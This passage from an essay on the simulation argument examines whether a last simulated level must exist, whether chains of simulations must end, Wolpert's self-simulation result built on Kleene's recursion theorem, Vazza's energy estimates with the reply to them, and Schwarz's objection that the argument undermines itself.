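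Chalmers's reply preserves the simulation argument only if some simulated worlds are rich. Suppose there were only base reality and one simulated level, and the sims could see that their world was impoverished. Only base reality would then contain experiences like ours, so the reply would avoid Carroll's conclusion but also defeat the simulation argument.

### Would a last-level world look poor from inside?

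Scott Alexander tries to describe a last-level world in the blog post *The View From Ground Level*, where he warns readers to treat any anthropic argument he makes as trolling. Such a world, he reasons, would have to rule out general-purpose computers, because any of them could run a full simulation with enough time and resources. But a general-purpose computer is simple compared with a brain, so a world with brains and no computers would be very strange. The simulators would probably have to run the brains separately and send the results in. An alien who dissected another alien's head might find a featureless crystal that somehow sent out nerve impulses, so these aliens could develop psychology but never neuroscience.

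Alexander then considers a less drastic restriction, under which only simulations with conscious inhabitants have to be impossible on the last level. People there could have as many computers as they liked, as long as the physics of their world left no room for consciousness. They would come to understand everything except their own minds. On this view, the more trouble we have explaining consciousness, the more we should suspect that we live on the last level.

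The joke is good, but it has a serious gap. If substrate-independence holds, simulators can't remove consciousness from a world's laws and still leave computers in it, because a large enough computer running the right program would be conscious. They could only hide the program. Our brains also don't look like the crystal. Their neurons follow the same chemistry as everything else, and we are puzzled by why their activity comes with experience, not by how it moves our limbs.

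Paul Torek, a commenter on the post, points out that Alexander's argument also overlooks finite resources. A last-level world can have good computers but not enough of them. How poor it would look depends on what its people can't do. If they can't simulate even one person, their computing must be very limited. The Bitcoin network alone does enough computing to run a million brains, even if the simulation is only 10% efficient. Bitcoin's chips can't be used for anything else, but if we are simulated, somebody above us is supplying that computation. By this strict standard, we don't seem to live on the last level if the estimate of the computation a brain needs is about right.

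A world that can't simulate a whole civilization would be much harder to recognize. Simulating ten billion brains at the same efficiency takes 10²⁷ operations per second, ten thousand times the Bitcoin figure. People in a world with a limit below that could live as we do now without knowing the limit existed. They also couldn't tell by comparing their world with the one above. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, notes that a simulated universe would presumably be smaller than the one whose computers run it, in the sense that it takes fewer bits and operations to describe. Ours might be tiny by our simulators' standards and still look enormous to us.

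Carroll raised a related worry with Bostrom in the podcast. Low-resolution simulations require less computing, so we might expect most observers to live in the lowest-resolution simulations that can contain them. Bostrom answered that simulators also care about what they get for their computing, and that the most common reasons for running simulations may require more than the minimum resolution. Carroll was not fully persuaded, and expected our own first simulations to be low-resolution. The question is hard to settle without knowing what simulators want.

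The last level could also be short-lived. In a comment on Carroll's post, Torek suggests that worlds with less computing behind them would run for less time without losing detail. Their people would seem to be approaching the point of running simulations until somebody switched them off. Bostrom likewise notes that if simulators step in early to save computing, most civilizations may be simulated and never run genuine simulations of their own. These worlds need not look poor, so Chalmers's rich-world evidence doesn't rule them out.

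The simulation argument is in danger only if every simulated world looks poor from inside. If only last-level worlds look poor, we can exclude them, and in a stack like Kipping's nearly all the remaining worlds are still simulated. If last-level worlds look like ours, they stay in the count, and everyone in them is simulated. In that case, Carroll's conclusion becomes a prediction that we will probably never simulate anyone, even if our physics seems to allow it.

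### Missing glitches

Harris argues that visible glitches should become more likely at deeper levels. Programmers at any level can make mistakes, and a mistake in one simulation can cause others in the simulations that run inside it. More layers also put more strain on base reality's limited computing power. If we have seen no glitches, that is some evidence that we are not many levels down.

Harris doesn't think the absence of glitches is enough to show that we are near base reality, because the number of worlds may grow faster than the share with glitches. In Kipping's example, each level after the first has 500 times as many worlds as the one above. Suppose that one world in a hundred is glitch-free at level 1, one in ten thousand at level 2 and one in a million at level 3. That leaves 10 glitch-free worlds at level 1, 50 at level 2 and 250 at level 3, plus base reality. Counting only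 glitch-free worlds lowers the last level's share from 99.8 per cent to about 80 per cent, so we would still most likely be there. If the glitch-free share fell by a factor of more than 500 with each further level, there would be fewer glitch-free worlds at deeper levels, and we should expect to be near the top.

Nobody knows the real rate, and Harris doubts that we can reliably estimate it. If simulators edit memories as Bostrom suggests, a world full of faults might look flawless to the people in it.

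## Must the chain of simulations end, and what can be known about the levels above?

Carroll's objection assumes that the chain of simulations has a lowest level. Whether it must have one is a separate question from whether it must have a base reality at the top, because a shortage of computing power can end the chain only at the bottom.

### Going down

Suppose each level has at most a fraction q of the computing power of the level above, where q is less than 1. If base reality has C operations per second, level k has at most C × qᵏ. However large C is, this limit eventually falls below the minimum needed to simulate conscious people, so there is a last level. In the worked example, q was 0.01 and the stack ended at level 8. With q at 0.99, it would end after about 3,700 levels.

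The chain of simulations could go on forever even if each level has less computing power than the one above, as long as no level falls to the minimum needed to run a simulation. Call that minimum M, and suppose base reality has 2M, level 1 has 1.5M, level 2 has 1.25M and so on. The excess over M halves each time, so no level ever falls to M. Wolpert (2024) mentions this possibility in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*.

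The arithmetic is sound, but a finite computer could not run such a stack at normal speed. It has to run the brains at every level, and the operations it uses for level 1 are not available for level 2. Every level needs at least some fixed number of operations per second, so infinitely many levels would need infinitely many. Even with no overhead and no simulated surroundings, a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second could run at most 10¹⁶ levels of ten billion people each.

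Unlimited time and memory in base reality would remove this limit. Simulators could run each level at a hundredth of the speed of the level above. In the worked example, every level would then have 10⁴² operations per second of its own time, as many as its simulators have. One second at level 5 would take about 300 years in base reality, and each further level would be a hundred times slower. But if base reality lasted forever and its memory could always grow, every moment at every level would eventually be simulated.

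### Going up

Computing power sets no such limit on the number of levels above us. Each level only needs more of it than the level it simulates. If our world could perform 10⁴² operations per second, the world above could perform 10⁴⁴, the next 10⁴⁶, and so on without end. Every world in this chain would have finite computing power, but enough to simulate the world below it.

A chain of simulations that continued upward without end would have no base reality. Everyone in it would be simulated, and no world would have a level number, since levels are counted from base reality. Bostrom's 2003 paper allows that the hierarchy may have to stop somewhere, but calls the metaphysical status of this claim obscure.

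The usual argument that the chain must end is that a simulation depends on the machine that runs it. If that machine is also simulated, it depends on another machine, and in an endless chain every machine would depend on another. On this view, none of them could run, just as people in a line who each plan to borrow the same book from the next person will never get it if nobody owns it.

Opponents reply that nothing is missing from an endless chain, because every machine in it is run by another machine above it. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* uses the same reasoning against the argument that nature needs a first cause, saying that once you have explained each member of a collection, nothing remains to be explained. Defenders of a first member answer that this still doesn't explain why there is a chain at all. But base reality leaves a similar question open,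 since nothing above it explains why it exists. Facts about computers won't settle this dispute, which is about whether dependent things must ultimately depend on something independent.

### Could a universe simulate itself?

Wolpert's paper discusses a stranger possibility, that a universe could contain a simulation of itself. Its main result depends on two assumptions. The first, the physical Church-Turing thesis, holds for a universe if a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory) could calculate the universe's state at any later time from its starting state. The second, the reverse thesis, holds if the universe contains a computer that can run any program a Turing machine can. A universe where the reverse thesis holds can simulate any other universe where the physical thesis holds.

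If both theses hold in the same universe, its computer seems like it should be able to simulate all of it. But the simulation would have to start from a complete description of the universe, including the computer with the program already loaded. The program would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on.

Programs can get around this. The simplest example is a program that prints its own text, which also works as an instruction in English:

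Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it. The quoted half supplies the words, and the unquoted half gives the steps for rebuilding the whole instruction from them, so the instruction never has to contain a complete copy of itself.

The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem extends this from printing to any calculation. For every computable function Q(x, y), there is a program e that outputs Q(x, e) when given the input x. In effect, e can use its own text in its calculation.

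To prove this, let S(t) be the program that takes an input x and runs program t on t's own text and x. Choose a program k that takes t and x and calculates Q(x, S(t)). Let e be S(k). Given x, program e runs k on k's own text and x, which gives Q(x, S(k)). Since S(k) is e, the output is Q(x, e).

Wolpert applies the theorem to the laws of a universe. Let g(t, w, n) be the state at time t of a universe whose computer starts with program n and whose other contents start in state w. By the physical thesis, g is computable, so for any chosen t there is a program n* that takes w and outputs g(t, w, n*). Wolpert also needs a slightly stronger form of the reverse thesis, which says the computer can start with n* loaded and read w from its surroundings. The computer will then finish in a finite time with a full record of its universe at time t, including its own state at that time.

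The computer can't finish until after t. If it had finished by then, its memory at t would have to hold a record of its own contents and of everything outside it, and this record would be longer than those contents.

If the people who run the program are part of the universe it simulates, the simulation contains copies of them running the same program, and each simulation lags behind the level above. Suppose the computer needs ten years to simulate one year. After a century, the first simulation has reached year 10, the one inside it year 1, and the next is about five weeks in. At any moment only finitely many simulations have taken even one step, so the computer never has to do an infinite amount of work.

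But the lemma doesn't guarantee copies within copies. Wolpert describes a computer that stores the starting data, counts steps until time t, and only then works out what the rest of the universe was doing. Its output is correct, but the computer had only been counting up to time t, so the universe it simulates contains no simulation yet. Nesting requires the computer to work on the simulation throughout. Wolpert gives a program that does this by calculating one past state of the universe after another, each including a memory that records the previous state.

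### What self-simulation leaves open

The argument for a last level assumes that each level must be computationally weaker than the one above. Wolpert argues that self-simulation refutes this assumption. Given enough time, the copies can indeed calculate anything the original can. But the stack in the worked example ends because operations run out, and each copy still gets fewer operations than the computer above it before base reality ends.

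The lemma concerns what can be computed, regardless of the resources required, and assumes that memory can always be extended. Wolpert doesn't assume that either thesis is true of our universe. He asks whether quantum mechanics might rule out self-simulation here, because its no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

Chalmers doubts in *Reality+* that a finite universe could simulate a copy of itself. Counting possible states supports him. Suppose a universe contains a computer with 900 bits of memory, and everything else in the universe takes 100 bits to describe. The universe has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states but its computer has only 2⁹⁰⁰, so the computer can't have a separate record for each. An infinite memory avoids the problem because it could store a copy of its entire contents in its even-numbered places and use the odd-numbered ones for everything else. Wolpert's computer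 has no upper limit on its memory, so the lemma is compatible with Chalmers's doubt.

A finite universe could still simulate part of itself. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) points out that simulating a universe involves no contradiction if the simulation leaves out the computer running it.

### Which universes can simulate which?

Wolpert represents universes as points in a graph, with an arrow from one universe to another if the first can simulate the second. If A can simulate B and B can simulate C, then A can simulate C. When both theses hold for every universe in the graph, each universe can simulate all the others and itself. Aliens could be simulating us while we simulate them. Several universes could also be simulating ours at once, in which case there is no single world above us.

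A loop of this kind does not by itself remove the need for a base reality, because an arrow only means that one universe is able to simulate another. If the universes actually run these simulations, each one indirectly simulates itself, and the simulated copy lags behind. The aliens in our simulation would be at an earlier point in their history than the aliens simulating us. Wolpert compares this to a spiral. Either the spiral has a top, which is a copy that nobody is simulating, or it has no top, and we are back to the question about endless chains.

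Wolpert also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs compute. So we could never be sure that our universe isn't simulating itself accurately up to some date, after which the simulated people and the originals will live different lives.

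Self-simulation would also complicate the simulation argument's count of simulated and unsimulated beings. If we were simulating ourselves, we would belong to both groups, and Wolpert sees no obvious answer to how many copies of us to count.

### What does our world tell us about the one above?

In *Our Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark objects that whether we are simulated depends on the computing resources of the universe where the simulation runs, not on ours, and we know essentially nothing about that universe's resources. Chalmers replies in *Online Appendices for Reality+* that any world containing ours can support whatever ours supports. He concedes that the objection may work against a version of the argument that goes directly from "we will create many sims" to "we are probably sims".

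This reply implies only a modest minimum for the world above, which must supply every operation that computers here actually carry out. The minimum doesn't include the operations of the planet-sized computers that our physics seems to allow, because our simulators might stop us before we built one. It also applies to the number of operations, not their speed.

### How much energy would a simulation of our world take?

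In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), Vazza argues that a universe with our physics could not simulate ours. The calculation starts with the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of a given energy and radius can contain. It then uses the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is lower for colder computers. Vazza assumes a computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and considers three simulations.

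| What is simulated | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg of energy, and encoding a copy of it would take about 10³⁰ times that much. Encoding the Earth in full detail would take roughly the energy released by converting all the mass of a star cluster to energy, and each step of the simulation would take about as much again.

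The low-resolution Earth needs only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but simulating it would be too slow. Vazza bases the smallest detail on the wavelength of the most energetic neutrinos yet detected, since these particles can pass through the planet. Following them requires time steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest kind that physics allows, would need 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds to simulate one second. That is about 1.3 million years, though the paper gives 14 million.

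The result depends heavily on the time step. Vazza also tries 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval measured directly in a laboratory. Each simulated second then takes at most about three hours, but the power required is still comparable to that of a quasar or a collision between galaxy clusters.

Edge and Brown (2026) published a reply in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*, under the same title. They also make their case in the Simulism article *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They argue that Vazza calculates the resources needed to simulate physics, whereas Bostrom's simulators only have to produce coherent experiences. Bostrom had already said that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level was infeasible without new physics. The Simulism article quotes Bostrom's FAQ, where he names Vazza's paper as one that misses the point.

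Vazza considers a simulation of experiences alone, but thinks that people who share a world and do experiments in it would soon need a detailed model of the whole planet. Simulism calls this an assertion without an argument. The neutrino example suggests that the criticism is fair. Physicists detect a neutrino that crosses the Earth only as a flash in a detector, and a simulator could produce flashes with the right statistics without tracking anything through the rock. Vazza allows in a footnote that simulators could feed astronomers false data about the sky, but doesn't explain why they couldn't do the same with neutrinos.

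Simulating Vazza's low-resolution Earth at one operation per bit per step takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second, while simulating ten billion brains takes 10²⁶. The figure for a convincing world lies between the two, because simulators can't fake everything.

Vazza's conclusion is also limited to simulators with physics like ours. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with different values for six physical constants, and found some that could run the low-resolution Earth in real time on a reasonable amount of power. Their constants differed from ours by many orders of magnitude. Vazza thinks we could say nothing if the laws themselves were different. So the estimates are evidence against descendants simulating our whole planet in fine physical detail, but they don't rule out an upward chain in which each world is much richer than the one it simulates.

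### Can we trust the evidence that leads us upward?

Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, thinks the problem starts earlier. The simulation argument relies on what we have learned about brains and computers, but if its conclusion is true, our methods of learning about the world are probably unreliable. The conclusion then takes away our reason for accepting the premises.

Schwarz compares this with an argument about Boltzmann brains, brains formed by random movements of matter. Suppose physics implies that the universe contains a great many of them with experiences just like ours. Then, by the indifference principle, we are probably Boltzmann brains. But we also know from physics that we live on a planet, and Boltzmann brains don't. We have to give up either our physics or the principle, and Schwarz gives up the principle. On this view, we should give very little credence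 to scenarios in which our experiences are misleading, however many people are in them.

The comparison is weaker if Chalmers is right that the tables and trees in a simulation are real things made of bits. Simulated people could then be right about nearly everything they believe exists, and wrong only in believing that nothing else does. Schwarz accepts that in this case the argument need not undermine itself, but still considers an extra layer of reality improbable unless we need to assume one. For anyone who agrees, a stack of many levels is harder to believe in than a single simulation. This objection doesn't affect Chalmers's minimum, which depends only on the computing that happens in our world and not on the belief that nothing lies beyond it.

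Schwarz also questions common assumptions about simulators' aims. Most programs that generate experiences would generate poor and chaotic ones, so our orderly experiences count somewhat against our being simulated. The natural reply is that simulators would want their sims to have rich lives, but Schwarz asks what entitles us to any view about what simulators want before we have evidence. A simulation may not even have simulators, since the computer running it could have formed by chance.

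Simulators might not be able to watch the world they run. Wolpert points out that they could run ours in encrypted form, using a method that computes on data without decrypting it, and we would notice nothing unusual. If they lost the key, their computer would still simulate us correctly, but our laws of physics would look like random noise to them.
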